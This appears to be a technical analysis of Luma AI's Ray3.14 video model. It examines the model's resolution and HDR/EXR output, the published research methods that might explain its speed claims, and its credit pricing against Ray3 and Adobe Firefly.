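Ray3.14 can't generate 4K natively, so the upscaler must produce 16 times as many pixels as a 540p clip has, 9 times as many as a 720p clip or 4 times as many as a 1080p clip. Upscaling is therefore most likely to preserve the rope in the yacht clip if the user starts at 1080p. Adobe's Firefly application also offers 4K for Ray3.14, according to Adobe's *Generate videos using Luma AI video generation models*. That output is presumably upscaled too.

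Luma AI introduced the upscaler with Ray3 and said it adds no blur or motion faults. That would be unusual, given the problems researchers have found in other upscalers, and Luma published no measurements with the claim.

Ray3 also has a feature called Hi-Fi, which Luma AI describes as a diffusion technique that adds fine detail to a draft while keeping its people, motion and composition. Luma advertises Hi-Fi for turning drafts into 4K footage, but the Hi-Fi steps in its December price list stop at 1080p. The ordinary upscaler probably handles the step from 1080p to 4K.

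### Bit depth, brightness and colour

Adding pixels doesn't widen the range of brightness and colour each pixel can record. A pixel stores one number each for red, green and blue, and bit depth is the number of binary digits in each number. Eight bits, the usual depth for standard dynamic range (SDR), allow 256 levels per colour, ten bits allow 1,024 and twelve allow 4,096.

Colourists, who adjust the colour and brightness of finished footage, notice the difference between eight-bit and ten-bit files when they make large adjustments. Suppose an evening sky covers 20 of the 256 levels in an eight-bit file, and a colourist increases the contrast fourfold. The sky now spans 80 levels but still has only 20 different values, so it shows stripes, known as banding. In a ten-bit file, the same sky would have started with about 80 values.

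High dynamic range (HDR) also lets a file record brighter values. One of Luma's sample prompts for Ray3 describes a man welding a spaceship at night. If white paper has a brightness of 1, the welding arc might be 16 and the sparks 4. A standard dynamic range (SDR) file stops at 1, so it records both as the same white. If a colourist then darkens the shot by four stops, which divides the light by 16, the arc and sparks both turn the same grey. In an HDR file they become 1 and 0.25, so the sparks remain distinct from the arc.

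Luma AI's *Color Space Field Guide* (2026) describes Ray3.14's professional output as 16-bit "half-float" OpenEXR files in the ACES2065-1 colour space, with linear light values. Half-float numbers have 1,024 steps within each doubling of brightness, over about 30 doublings, so dark areas get steps as fine as bright ones. "Linear" means that twice the light gives twice the value. Visual-effects artists want linear values because they can then add a generated flame to a filmed shot the way real light adds up.

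ACES2065-1 is a colour space in a system developed by the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences. A colour space defines every colour as a mixture of three primaries. The primaries of ordinary high-definition television leave out many strong colours. ACES2065-1 uses a set called AP0, whose primaries are far enough apart to cover all the colours people can see. Studios use it to exchange footage, because it can hold the colours of any current camera or screen. A colourist can then convert a generated shot and a filmed one to the same working space and grade them side by side.

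EXR stores each frame as a separate file, so five seconds of video makes 120 files. At 1080p, they would take up about 1.5 gigabytes without compression. Luma compresses them with DWAB, which discards a little of the picture. Luma has also advertised 10- and 12-bit EXR, but the format doesn't support those bit depths. Those figures probably apply to the HDR video files that Luma offers separately.

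### Where Ray3.14 supports HDR

Ray3.14 can generate HDR video from text or a still image at 540p, 720p and 1080p, with or without EXR files, for at least four times the price of SDR. At launch, Ray3's HDR and EXR downloads stopped at 720p, but by December 2025 the price list included 1080p HDR through a Hi-Fi step from 720p. Like Modify Video, Draft Mode seems to lack HDR in Ray3.14, since Luma lists no price for it. Ray3 could also convert existing SDR footage to HDR. According to Barona, Ray3.14 offers HDR only for clips generated from text and images, so conversion seems to be available only in Ray3.

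An uploaded still image is normally SDR. If a lamp in it is a flat white disc, the model has to invent the brightness inside the disc, which may look natural but doesn't recover what the camera missed.

Users can't judge the HDR from Luma's preview. According to the *Colorspace Field Guide*, an earlier version of Luma AI's guide, previews are compressed into the SDR range, while the EXR files keep the full data.

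### Whether the files contain what Luma promises

A 16-bit file can hold a picture with no more dynamic range than an ordinary video, so the format alone doesn't show that a video is high dynamic range. Luma says it trained the model to generate brightness values well above white and never compresses them to suit a screen, but it has not explained how.

Researchers have published at least two ways to generate HDR video. *HDR Video Generation via Latent Alignment with Logarithmic Encoding* (2026) describes LumiVid, which puts brightness on a logarithmic scale so that a very wide range fits into numbers an existing video model can handle. *Generating HDR Video from SDR Video* (2026) describes a method that uses a model to produce several SDR versions of a clip at different exposures and then merges them. The second paper also compares its results with LumiVid's and finds that some LumiVid scenes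 were still partly compressed for a screen, so their values were not truly linear. An EXR file from Luma could have the same fault, and a viewer might not notice it until a colourist changed the exposure.

The LumiVid researchers show their clips four stops darker and four stops brighter to reveal what the highlights and shadows contain. Anyone could run the same test on the four Ray3 clips that Luma AI's product page offers as EXR downloads, but no one appears to have published one for Ray3 or Ray3.14. *Ray3 Evaluation Report* (Day and Motwani, 2025), Luma's own assessment, calls Ray3 the only video model with true HDR and compares its colour range with that of other models, but its text gives no measured brightness range. Adobe, Luma's launch partner, called Ray3 only "one of the first" models with native HDR.

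No one seems to have independently tested Ray3.14's 1080p detail either. A simple test would be to shrink a 1080p frame to 720p, enlarge it again and compare it with the original. If the two look the same, the frame had no more detail than 720p could hold. The closest outside check is fxguide's yacht test, which used Ray3 in Firefly months before Ray3.14 was released. fxguide found the results "dramatically better" than those of Luma's earlier models but still not reliable enough for production.

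## How video generation is made faster

Native 1080p needs more computation than 720p, yet Luma also advertises Ray3.14 as faster than Ray3. At 720p, it is four times as fast according to Luma AI's announcement and five times as fast according to Barona's FAQ, but neither source gives a generation time, a processor or a test method. If a clip took two minutes with Ray3, it would take 30 seconds at four times the speed and 24 seconds at five times.

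In its press release, Luma AI also claims a shorter "time-to-first-frame" than its competitors. A diffusion model that works on the whole clip at once finishes all the frames together, apart from decoding, so the first frame should take about as long as the whole clip.

### Where the time goes

A user's wait is roughly

wait = queue + (steps × runs per step × time per run) + decoding

where a run is one pass of the denoiser over the latent. Engineers can reduce every term. Wu, Min and colleagues (2026), in *JetDiffusion*, reduced all of them except the queue for Wan2.1, an open video model with 14 billion parameters. The table gives the time for one 77-frame clip at about 720p on an RTX 5090, a graphics card for home computers. Each row includes the changes above it.

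| Change | Time per clip | Gain from this change |
|---|---|---|
| Original model: 50 steps with guidance | 3,177 s | |
| No separate run for guidance | 1,591 s | 2.0 times |
| 3 steps instead of 50 | 100 s | 15.9 times |
| Sparse attention with 4-bit numbers | 34.7 s | 2.9 times |
| 4-bit numbers in the other large layers | 15.6 s | 2.2 times |
| Lighter decoder | 11.6 s | 1.3 times |

Wu and colleagues estimated some of the slower times instead of measuring them. Their figures imply that one run of the original denoiser took about 32 seconds and everything outside the denoiser took about 5. Those 5 seconds were negligible when a clip took 53 minutes, but they were a third of the total once most of the speedups had been applied and a clip took 15.6 seconds, so a lighter decoder had become worthwhile. Attention became about 30 times faster, but generating the whole clip became only 2.9 times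 faster because the other layers took as long as before.

Together, the changes made the model 273 times faster. Several of them, alone or in combination, could produce a fourfold gain.

### Why a model can't simply take larger steps

Reducing the number of steps saves the most time, but an ordinary model produces bad results with only a few. Flow matching, a common variant of diffusion, shows why. Its training mixes a real latent x₀ with noise x₁ along a straight line:

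x_t = (1 − t)x₀ + t x₁

At t = 1 the mixture is pure noise, and at t = 0 it is the real latent. The velocity along this line is v = x₁ − x₀. Many different pairs of latent and noise can produce the same mixture, so the network learns the average of their velocities, which *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling* (2025) calls the marginal velocity and which researchers write as u(x_t, t). To generate a clip, the program starts from noise at time t and moves to an earlier time s by

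x_s = x_t + (s − t) × u(x_t, t)

Each step assumes that the velocity stays constant throughout. The individual training lines are straight, but the path that follows their average velocity usually curves, so a large step leaves it.

A model that generates a single number instead of a video makes the error easy to calculate. Let the real data have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and let the noise have a standard deviation of 1. The average velocity is then

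u(x, t) = x × (t − 0.25(1 − t)) / (t² + 0.25(1 − t)²)

Suppose the noise is 1. The correct path falls to 0.56 at t = 0.5 and to 0.45 at t = 0.2, then rises to 0.5. The velocity at the start is 1, so a single step lands on 1 − 1 = 0. A single step from any other starting value also lands on 0. With two steps, the program reaches 0.5 halfway, where the velocity is 0.6, and then lands on 0.5 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.2.

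| Equal steps | Standard deviation of the output |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 |
| 4 | 0.34 |
| 8 | 0.41 |
| 50 | 0.49 |
| Exact path | 0.5 |

The network in this example makes no mistakes, so all of the error comes from the step size. When the output spread is 0, every attempt gives the average, which in a video model would be the same blur each time.

Song and Zhou, who did part of the work at Luma, argue in *Ideas in Inference-time Scaling can Benefit Generative Pre-training Algorithms* (2025) that better training can't solve this while the network receives only x_t and t as input. Such a network outputs the same velocity whatever the target time s, so all the points it can reach lie on a straight line. In the example, a velocity of 0.5 would take the value 1 to the correct endpoint, 0.5, but would put it at 0.75 halfway, where the correct value is 0.56. Song and Zhou propose giving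 the network s as an additional input, so that it can learn a different velocity for each length of jump.

### Learning from a slower model

Engineers usually make a few-step model by distillation. They first train an ordinary model, the teacher, and then train a second, the student, to produce similar results in fewer steps. The student often starts as a copy of the teacher.

In trajectory distillation, the student learns to cover several of the teacher's steps in one. If the teacher in the example takes 50 steps to get from 1 to 0.49, the student learns to go there directly and also copies the teacher's small error. In NVIDIA's variant, Parallel Decoding Distillation, the student predicts several of the teacher's small steps in a single run, and the program adds them up. The student needs four to eight runs per clip, while the teacher, Wan2.1 with guidance, needs 100.

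Distribution matching trains the student to produce videos like the teacher's without requiring it to follow the teacher's path. Carnegie Mellon University's *Accelerating Video Generation through Distillation* (2025) describes a university student project, done with NVIDIA and the video company Pika, that used this method. The method adds a third network, a critic, which continually learns what the student's current output looks like. Given a noisy clip, the teacher estimates the change that would make it more like the teacher's videos, and the critic estimates the change that would make it more like the student's. Training then moves the student's output in the direction of the first change minus the second.

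In the one-number example, suppose the student's outputs have a spread of 0.3 instead of the teacher's 0.5, and one of them is 0.4. For a bell curve with average 0, the direction of higher probability is −x/σ², where σ is the spread (standard deviation). This gives −0.4/0.25 = −1.6 for the teacher and −0.4/0.09 = −4.4 for the critic. The teacher's value minus the critic's is +2.8, so training moves the student's output away from 0. This widens the student's spread until it matches the teacher's.

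The project reduced Wan2.1 from 50 steps to four. On one A100 processor, the time to generate a 480p video fell from 219.7 to 14.2 seconds, a 15-fold speedup. The reduction in steps explains only a 12.5-fold speedup. The rest most likely came from the student model not needing a separate run for guidance.

Researchers disagree about which kind of distillation damages video less. According to the Carnegie Mellon project, training a model to follow the teacher's path in only a few steps tends to give over-smoothed, low-contrast results. NVIDIA's researchers, who work on a path-based method, say that distribution matching is hard to train and produces videos with less variety and less motion. A customer might notice the loss of variety when several videos made from the same prompt look nearly alike.

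Distillation takes much less computing than training a large video model from scratch. NVIDIA reports that its FastGen software distilled the 14-billion-parameter Wan2.1 into a two-step model in 16 hours on 64 H100 processors. Luma had four months between Ray3 and Ray3.14, which would have been ample time for distillation.

### Inductive Moment Matching

Luma's researchers have tried to train a few-step model from the start, without a teacher. *Inductive Moment Matching* (Zhou, Ermon and Song, March 2025) describes their first method for this. The network receives both the current time t and the target time s, as Song and Zhou recommend, and learns to jump between any two times.

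Training works by induction. For three times s < r < t, the network jumps to s from slightly noisy samples at r and, separately, from noisier samples at t. The two sets of results should have the same distribution, so training changes the longer jump to match the shorter one. When t is very close to s, the network hardly has to change the sample, so its result is nearly correct even before training. Those short jumps serve as targets for slightly longer ones, and so on up to a single jump from pure noise.

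The method compares two sets of results using maximum mean discrepancy, a statistic based on how similar samples are within each set and between the sets. With a suitable similarity measure, it accounts for the average, the spread and all the higher "moments" of a distribution. Minimising it pulls the network's outputs towards the target samples and pushes them away from one another, which stops them from all collapsing to one value, as they did in the one-step example. Zhou and colleagues prove that consistency models, an older few-step method, are a special case that uses a single sample, so nothing pushes the outputs apart. They think this partly explains why consistency models are unstable in training.

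The researchers tested the method on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, and measured quality by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). FID uses features from a trained network to compare the statistics of generated and real images, and a lower score is better. With eight steps, the method scored 1.99 on 256×256-pixel images. *Breaking the Algorithmic Ceiling in Pre-Training with Inductive Moment Matching* (Song and Zhou, 2025) compares this with 2.27 for a standard diffusion model and 2.15 for flow matching, both of which took about 30 times as many steps.

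The method proved hard to use on large models. Every comparison needs several samples at once, which takes a lot of memory if each sample is a video. *Pushing the Limit of Efficient Inference-Time Scaling with Terminal Velocity Matching* (Zhou and Haque, 2025) reports that the method also depends on FP16, a number format that distinguishes close values better than BF16, which engineers prefer for training large models.

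### Terminal Velocity Matching

Two months before Ray3.14, Luma's researchers released a second method that avoids both problems. Zhou, Parger and colleagues (2025), in *Terminal Velocity Matching*, begin with the exact result of following the average velocity from time t to time s, which they call the displacement map:

ψ(x_t, t, s) = x_t + ∫ₜˢ u(x_r, r) dr

The integral adds up infinitely many tiny steps. Subtracting the starting point gives the net displacement, f(x_t, t, s) = ψ(x_t, t, s) − x_t. A network that knew f could generate a sample in one run. In the one-number example, the exact map from pure noise is

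ψ(x, 1, s) = x × √(s² + 0.25(1 − s)²)

At s = 0, this gives 0.5x, so one jump produces outputs with exactly the right spread of 0.5.

Training the network directly on ψ would require computing the integral for every training example, with many runs each time. The researchers avoid this by differentiating with respect to the end time s, which gives the terminal-velocity condition:

d/ds f(x_t, t, s) = u(ψ(x_t, t, s), s)

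The left side is how fast the landing point moves as the target time s changes, and the right side is the true velocity at that point. If the two are equal for every s between t and 0, the jump from t to 0 ends in the right place.

For a starting value of 1 and s = 0.5, the exact map lands on 0.56, and its landing point moves at a rate of 0.67. The velocity formula also gives 0.67 there, so the condition holds. An ordinary single step does not meet the condition, because it lands on 0.5 and its landing point moves at a rate of 1, while the true velocity there is 0.6.

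The method uses one network, F_θ, for both the jump and the velocity:

f_θ(x_t, t, s) = (s − t) F_θ(x_t, t, s)

u_θ(x_t, t) = F_θ(x_t, t, t)

Since the true velocity u is unknown, the training uses the network's own estimate of it, u_θ, and at the same time trains that estimate on real data. The loss has a term for each task:

loss = average of ‖d/ds f_θ(x_t, t, s) − u_θ(x_t + f_θ(x_t, t, s), s)‖² + ‖u_θ(x_s, s) − v_s‖²

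The last term is the ordinary flow-matching loss, where v_s is the velocity between a real sample and its noise. When s equals t, the net displacement is zero and the terminal-velocity condition reduces to flow matching, which matches the velocity at the current point. Flow matching is therefore a special case of Terminal Velocity Matching.

Zhou and colleagues also prove that the distance between the distribution of the model's outputs and that of the real data is at most the suitably weighted loss plus a constant that training can't reduce. The proof assumes that a small change in the network's input can't cause an arbitrarily large change in its output. Standard diffusion transformers lack this property, and their internal values suddenly jumped during training in the researchers' tests. The researchers solved the problem by changing how the network normalises those values.

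The method requires more computation during training because the derivative in the loss needs an extra calculation through the attention layers. Common software handles this calculation inefficiently, so Luma's team wrote its own attention program. On eight H100 processors, a training step took 0.95 seconds, compared with 0.81 for MeanFlow, the rival method described in *Mean Flows for One-step Generative Modeling*. Memory use was about 50% higher, but training was steadier. MeanFlow differentiates with respect to the start of the jump instead of the end, which brings the noisy velocity of individual training pairs into the calculation.

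### What Luma's image results show

Zhou and colleagues tested Terminal Velocity Matching on ImageNet with networks of about the same size as its competitors'.

| Method | Denoiser runs | FID at 256 × 256 pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion (DiT) | 500 | 2.27 |
| Flow matching (SiT) | 500 | 2.15 |
| Inductive Moment Matching | 16 | 1.99 |
| MeanFlow | 1 | 3.43 |
| MeanFlow | 2 | 2.93 |
| Terminal Velocity Matching, guidance 2 | 1 | 3.29 |
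| Terminal Velocity Matching, guidance 2 | 2 | 2.80 |
| Terminal Velocity Matching, guidance 1.75 | 1 | 4.58 |
| Terminal Velocity Matching, guidance 1.75 | 2 | 2.61 |
| Terminal Velocity Matching, guidance 1.75 | 4 | 1.99 |

The paper's two main results, 3.29 with one run and 1.99 with four, come from separate models trained with different guidance strengths. The model that does best with one run does worse with two. The researchers suspect that a network of this size can't learn every length of jump equally well. At 512 by 512 pixels, the best scores were 4.32 with one run and 2.94 with four.

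Terminal Velocity Matching includes guidance in its training, so each step runs the model once instead of twice. This contributes a factor of two to Luma's best-known speed figure for the method, a 25-fold speedup that Zhou and Haque report for a text-to-image model with more than 10 billion parameters. The model needs four runs to make an image, while ordinary diffusion needs 100 (50 steps with two runs each). Zhou and Haque judged the images to be of roughly the same quality and invited readers to guess which were which, but published no score for that comparison. The speedup is a ratio of model runs, so it leaves out the text encoder and the decoder.

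All these results are for still images, and FID on single photographs doesn't measure whether a video model gets movement right. Zhou and Haque say that engineers can apply the method to an ordinary diffusion model after its main training, without a teacher. Luma could in principle have converted Ray3 this way instead of training a new model.

### Cheaper runs

Engineers can also make each run faster by storing and multiplying numbers with fewer bits. Large networks usually use 16-bit numbers. With eight-bit numbers, the processor moves half as much data, and recent chips can do more multiplications per second. The saving varies widely. *Seeing Voices* (2025), which describes a model that generates people speaking, reports that using eight-bit multiplication throughout the denoiser cut generation time by only 5%. In the *JetDiffusion* table, switching the large layers outside attention to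 four bits more than doubled the speed.

Four bits allow only 16 values, so rounding errors grow. Wu and colleagues measured the effect on a smaller Wan2.1 model with VBench, an automated set of video quality tests. A three-step model that they trained directly in four bits scored 81.67, compared with 82.33 in eight bits. When they first trained each layer to reproduce the output of its 16-bit original, the four-bit score rose to 82.72.

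Engineers can speed up attention by making it sparse, which means skipping some of the comparisons, and by lowering its precision. *TurboDiffusion* (2025) combines both with distillation and eight-bit layers to make generation 100 to 200 times faster. On the RTX 5090, Wu and colleagues found that low precision alone made the attention step 3.7 times faster, skipping 90% of the comparisons made it 6.2 times faster, and doing both made it 29.9 times faster. On a GB300, a data-centre processor, doing both made attention only 8.0 times faster, and the complete system was 119 times faster, compared with 273 times on the RTX 5090. The same methods can therefore produce very different speedups on different processors, and Luma hasn't disclosed which processors it used.

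A system can also reuse earlier results. *Seeing Voices* reports that late in sampling, the denoiser's outputs with and without the prompt are very similar, and that attention results change little from one step to the next. Storing and reusing them cut generation time by 40% without a visible loss of quality.

### Kernels and AMD processors

A calculation's speed also depends on its kernels, the small programs that carry out operations on a processor. A "fused" kernel does several operations on the data before returning it to memory, so it avoids writing and rereading intermediate results as a poorly designed kernel does. Wu and colleagues fused two preparatory operations for attention and cut their time from 1.20 to 0.73 milliseconds. This made the whole attention step only 5% faster, so engineers usually need many such improvements to make a noticeable difference.

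Luma engineer Keegan McCallum said in a June 2025 talk that about ten people at the company worked on making models run faster (McCallum, 2025, *Dream Machine*). In its slides for MLSys, Luma AI lists custom kernels and graph capture, which records a sequence of operations so that the processor can repeat it without waiting for separate instructions.

Luma AI's fullest account of how it runs video models is a July 2026 article about AMD processors. The company wrote that it now uses thousands of AMD's MI325X chips to serve customers and that about 90% of its code ran on them immediately. The eight-bit versions of its models and its custom kernels also worked, although engineers had to switch the attention computation to AMD's own software. Each chip has enough memory to hold all the networks needed for video editing, which avoids slow transfers from the main computer. Two or three engineers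 prepared the editing system for customers in about two weeks, and human reviewers found no loss of quality.

Luma's article reports no speedup, and it is about Ray3.2, which was released more than four months after Ray3.14. Luma also had AMD processors before Ray3 came out, since McCallum described a fleet of H100 and AMD chips in June 2025. More or better processors might explain part of Ray3.14's gain, but the article isn't evidence of that.

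### Decoding and queues

As sampling gets faster, decoding takes up more of the remaining time. *FastFrames* (2026) explains that the decoder enlarges the latent in several stages and runs compute-heavy operations at each size. The paper replaces the decoder with a component about a hundred times faster. *Matrix-Game 3.0* (2026), which describes a system for generating interactive video, removes parts of the decoder instead. Removing half made decoding 2.6 times faster, and removing three quarters made it 5.2 times faster. The system also decodes on a separate processor while eight others run the denoiser.

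None of this shortens the queue, which can be the longest part of a user's wait. When Luma launched Dream Machine in June 2024, the backlog approached 100,000 requests, even though the company increased its processors from about 500 to 5,000 within hours. Later, Luma served its highest-paying customers first, and McCallum reported that some users on cheaper plans waited seven to nine hours. Luma then set a maximum acceptable wait for each plan and began ranking urgent jobs by how much of that time had passed. Ray3.14 can also run in Relaxed Mode, which Barona says may be slower.

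A faster video model can cut waiting time by a larger factor than it cuts processing time. In the simplest queueing model, the average wait is S × ρ/(1 − ρ), where S is the time per job and ρ is the share of time the processor is busy. If jobs take 120 seconds and the processor is busy 90% of the time, users wait 18 minutes on average. If each job takes 30 seconds and demand stays the same, the processor is busy 22.5% of the time and the average wait falls to 9 seconds. But demand often rises to fill the added capacity. When Luma's chief executive announced on launch day that capacity had grown tenfold, the queue grew from about 300 requests to 1,400.

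Luma's claim of four times faster "generation" suggests that it measured processing time and left out the queue, but the announcement doesn't specify this.

### Draft Mode

Luma's figures for Draft Mode vary even more than those for Ray3.14. In its September 2025 press release for Ray3, Luma said both that users could explore ideas "up to 20x faster" and that the mode made test videos up to 10 times faster than usual. The figure on its product page is 5 times. The figures might refer to different resolutions or to best and typical cases, but Luma doesn't state what it compared.

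Luma hasn't published the resolution of its drafts. If they were 640 by 360 pixels, each frame would have a quarter as many pixels as a 720p frame and a ninth as many as a 1080p frame. The denoiser would then do 4 to 16 times less work than at 720p and 9 to 81 times less than at 1080p, depending on how much of that work is attention. Lower resolution alone could therefore account for all three of Luma's figures, although Draft Mode may also use fewer steps.

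If the product page's figure is for 720p, Ray3 took a fifth as long to generate a draft as a full-quality clip. Ray3.14 generates the full-quality clip in a quarter or a fifth of Ray3's time, so a customer could get a finished 720p clip in about the time Ray3 took to make a draft. Luma hasn't disclosed whether drafts also became faster.

### Which method Ray3.14 uses

A fourfold speedup is compatible with very different designs. Suppose Ray3 needed 40 steps with guidance, 1.5 seconds per run and 10 seconds for decoding, or 130 seconds in total. (These numbers are invented.) Each of the following designs would take 32.5 seconds:

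| Design | Denoiser runs | Time per run |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer steps and no separate guidance run | 15 | 1.5 s |
| Same number of runs, with sparse attention, lower precision or more processors | 80 | 0.28 s |
| Half the steps and a moderately faster denoiser | 40 | 0.56 s |
| Four-step generation with a much larger denoiser | 4 | 5.6 s |

Luma doesn't appear to have stated which method it used. Its announcement, press release, FAQ and product page give only the result. *Towards Efficient Inference-Time Scaling without Distillation*, a 2026 slide deck by Zhou, the lead researcher on Terminal Velocity Matching, mentions Ray3 as Luma's text-to-video model, but its only large-scale example of Terminal Velocity Matching is a text-to-image model.

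Fewer denoiser runs are still the most likely explanation for most of the gain. Reducing them saves more than any other change, and Luma could have used either of two methods it had already published, or distillation. The lower price also suggests that Ray3.14 needs less computation per clip, since using more processors would shorten the wait without making a clip cheaper to produce. But if Luma had cut Ray3 from 100 runs to four and changed nothing else, the gain should have been much larger than fourfold. Either Ray3 already used relatively few runs, or Luma spent part of the saving on a larger or better model, or its method removed a smaller share of the runs.

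Timing tests could help narrow down how Luma made Ray3.14 faster. Running the model fewer times per clip speeds up short and long clips by about the same factor, while sparse attention helps more as clips get longer or higher in resolution. A tester could compare Ray3 and Ray3.14 on clips of 5 and 10 seconds, at 540p and 720p, repeating each test enough to average out differences in queue time. However, Luma's pricing page no longer lists the original Ray3, so outsiders may no longer be able to run this test in Dream Machine.

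## What a second of video costs

Luma's price claim is easier to check than its speed claim because the company published its charges for both models. Celina B's December 2025 list gives the charges for Ray3, and Barona's FAQ gives those for Ray3.14.

Luma charges in credits. Each subscription includes a monthly allowance, and in December 2025 subscribers could buy top-ups at $4 for 1,200 credits, or a third of a cent each. Top-up credits then lasted 12 months, while unused monthly credits expired at the end of the billing cycle. The table shows the charges in dollars for five seconds of ordinary (SDR) video at the top-up rate.

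| Setting | Ray3 | Ray3.14 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draft Mode | 60 credits ($0.20) | 20 credits ($0.07) | −67% |
| 540p | 160 credits ($0.53) | 50 credits ($0.17) | −69% |
| 720p | 320 credits ($1.07) | 100 credits ($0.33) | −69% |
| 1080p | 330 credits ($1.10) | 400 credits ($1.33) | +21% |

The 540p and 720p prices fell by a factor of 3.2, slightly more than Luma had promised. But the price at 1080p, the resolution in the announcement's headline, rose by 21%. A 1080p clip from Ray3.14 costs four times as much as a 720p clip.

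In its press release, Luma AI promised the threefold cut for "a typical 5-second video" and recommended the new prices for advertising campaigns that need many formats and regional versions. The cost of twenty regional versions of a five-second advert would have dropped from about $21 to $7 at 720p. At 1080p, which Luma AI describes in the release as suitable for broadcast, it would have risen from $22 to about $27.

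In Luma's defence, native 1080p takes more computation than the upscaled 1080p that Ray3 probably offered, so the two are different products. Customers can still choose upscaled video. Luma AI's current pricing page lists upscaling to 1080p at 10 credits per second, so a five-second 720p clip from Ray3.14 costs 150 credits including upscaling, less than half of Ray3's 330.

### HDR and editing

In both lists, high dynamic range (HDR) costs four times as much as SDR, and HDR with EXR files costs seven times as much, so these options became cheaper by the same factor as SDR up to 720p. The next table gives the price in credits for five seconds of video.

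| Option | Ray3 | Ray3.14 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDR, 540p | 640 | 200 | −69% |
| HDR, 720p | 1,280 | 400 | −69% |
| HDR, 1080p | 1,880 | 1,600 | −15% |
| HDR with EXR, 540p | 1,120 | 350 | −69% |
| HDR with EXR, 720p | 2,240 | 700 | −69% |
| HDR with EXR, 1080p | 3,440 | 2,800 | −19% |
| Modify Video, 540p | 440 | 120 | −73% |
| Modify Video, 720p | 840 | 240 | −71% |
| Modify Video, 1080p | 850 | 960 | +13% |

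Ray3 had no single price for 1080p HDR, so the figures in the table add the cost of a 720p HDR clip to the cost of Hi-Fi, the step that raises it to 1080p. Celina B lists Hi-Fi at 120 credits per second, or 240 with EXR. The totals assume that customers paid for both the clip and Hi-Fi. If they did, 1080p became cheaper only for HDR, because Hi-Fi cost much more than the 10-credit option for SDR. Five seconds of 1080p HDR with EXR files still cost $9.33 at launch, as much as 28 ordinary 720p clips.

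### One job on both price lists

Few people pay for a single clip. Suppose a designer makes ten five-second drafts, picks an idea and generates it once at 1080p:

Ray3: 10 × 60 + 330 = 930 credits ($3.10)

Ray3.14: 10 × 20 + 400 = 600 credits ($2.00)

The designer saves 35%. The drafts cost 400 credits less, but the final clip costs 70 credits more. With a 720p final clip, the total would fall from 920 to 300 credits, a saving of 67%.

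With Ray3.14, each draft costs 40 credits less and each 1080p clip costs 70 more, so it is cheaper only when the designer makes more than 1.75 drafts per 1080p clip. Someone who makes one draft and one final clip pays 420 credits instead of 390. In the ten-draft job, Ray3.14 stays cheaper as long as the designer gets a good 1080p clip within five attempts.

The designer may need those extra attempts, because a new generation at 1080p may not reproduce the draft they liked. With Ray3, Hi-Fi could turn the chosen draft into a 720p clip for 200 credits, while generating a new one cost 320. Barona's list for Ray3.14 has no price for Hi-Fi.

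### The cost of a usable second

Customers pay for bad clips as well as good ones. The price that matters to an editor is therefore

cost per usable second = list price per second ÷ share of footage kept

At launch, Ray3.14 cost 6.7 cents per second of 720p video. An editor who keeps one clip in three pays 20 cents per usable second. If the editor also trims each kept clip from five seconds to three, the share of footage used falls to 20% and the cost rises to 33 cents per usable second.

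Luma hasn't published how much footage its customers keep. *Sora 2 Costs Ten Cents a Second* (2026), an article on the API directory APIs.io, passes on figures that other companies collected from users of OpenAI's Sora 2. They needed about three attempts per usable clip for separate shots, and nearly 17 when scenes had to match. With Ray3.14, those rates would mean:

| Resolution | List price per second | 3 attempts per usable clip | 16.67 attempts per usable clip |
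|---|---|---|---|
| 720p | $0.07 | $0.20 | $1.11 |
| 1080p | $0.27 | $0.80 | $4.44 |

The attempt counts are second-hand and describe another company's model, so they are only a rough guide. They still show that needing scenes to match can affect the cost more than Luma's price cut did.

Better quality could also make up for Ray3.14's higher 1080p price. An editor who keeps 33% of Ray3's 1080p footage would pay the same per usable second with Ray3.14 if they kept 40%. The improvements Luma announced make a gain of that size plausible, but nobody seems to have measured it.

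In *Pricing*, its price guide for developers using Ray3.2, Luma AI promises refunds when generation fails or moderation blocks the result. It still charges for a completed clip with visual errors, such as a penguin with three feet.

Some plans let users retry a clip in a slower mode without spending credits. Dynamic Business listed Luma's Unlimited plan at $75.99 a month around the launch, with 10,000 credits and unlimited use of the slower Relaxed Mode. The credits alone would have cost about $33 as top-ups, so most of the fee paid for Relaxed Mode and the plan's other benefits. The 10,000 credits covered 31 five-second clips at 720p from Ray3 or 100 from Ray3.14. At 1080p, they covered 30 from Ray3 or 25 from Ray3.14.

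### Where Luma sold the model

Ray3.14 was first available in Dream Machine and later came to Adobe Firefly. The earlier Ray3 model was available only in Firefly and Dream Machine for its first two weeks, according to Adobe (2025).

According to Adobe's *Generate video with Luma AI*, free Firefly users get a daily allotment of Ray3.14 generations, while Luma's other models require a paid plan. In Dream Machine, free accounts could use Ray3.14 only for drafts.

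Adobe has its own credits, with a different value from Luma's, and its price list leads to a different conclusion about 1080p. In September 2026, Adobe charged these rates for SDR video:

| Resolution | Ray3, Adobe credits per second | Ray3.14, Adobe credits per second | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 540p | 75 | 25 | −67% |
| 720p | 100 | 40 | −60% |
| 1080p | 125 | 80 | −36% |

(Adobe omits "per second" for Ray3.14, but the other video models on its list suggest that the rates are per second.) In Firefly, then, Ray3.14 is cheaper than Ray3 even at 1080p, where it costs only twice as much as at 720p. Adobe marks the Ray3.14 rates "for a limited time", so they may be promotional. Still, they show that sellers have some freedom in how much extra they charge for 1080p.

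Luma's own app has since become a broader product built around Luma Agents, AI systems that carry out creative projects across video, images, sound and text. Subscribers can also spend their Luma credits on other companies' models, including Google's Veo and Kuaishou's Kling, so a project in the app may not use a Luma video model at all.

### Whether developers could use it

According to Barona's FAQ, Ray3.14 had no API. The press release ends by describing Luma's models as available "via subscription or API", but that line is part of a standard company description and covers Luma's models in general. Luma did offer older models to developers. Amazon (2024), for example, announced that Ray2 would be available through Bedrock, Amazon's service for renting AI models.

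The FAQ is almost certainly right about Ray3.14. When Luma released Ray3.2 in June 2026, it wrote that the Ray model's full set of controls was available through an API "for the first time". Ray3.2 is also the only video model in Luma's current price guide for developers. An advertising agency that wanted to generate hundreds of clips automatically therefore had to wait for Ray3.2 or use another company's model.

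Luma AI's *Build with Luma APIs* mostly explains how to generate video with Ray3.2, but states in one answer that the API can't generate video. That answer is about Luma's image model, Uni-1, and probably dates from before Luma added video.

### Ray3.2 and later price changes

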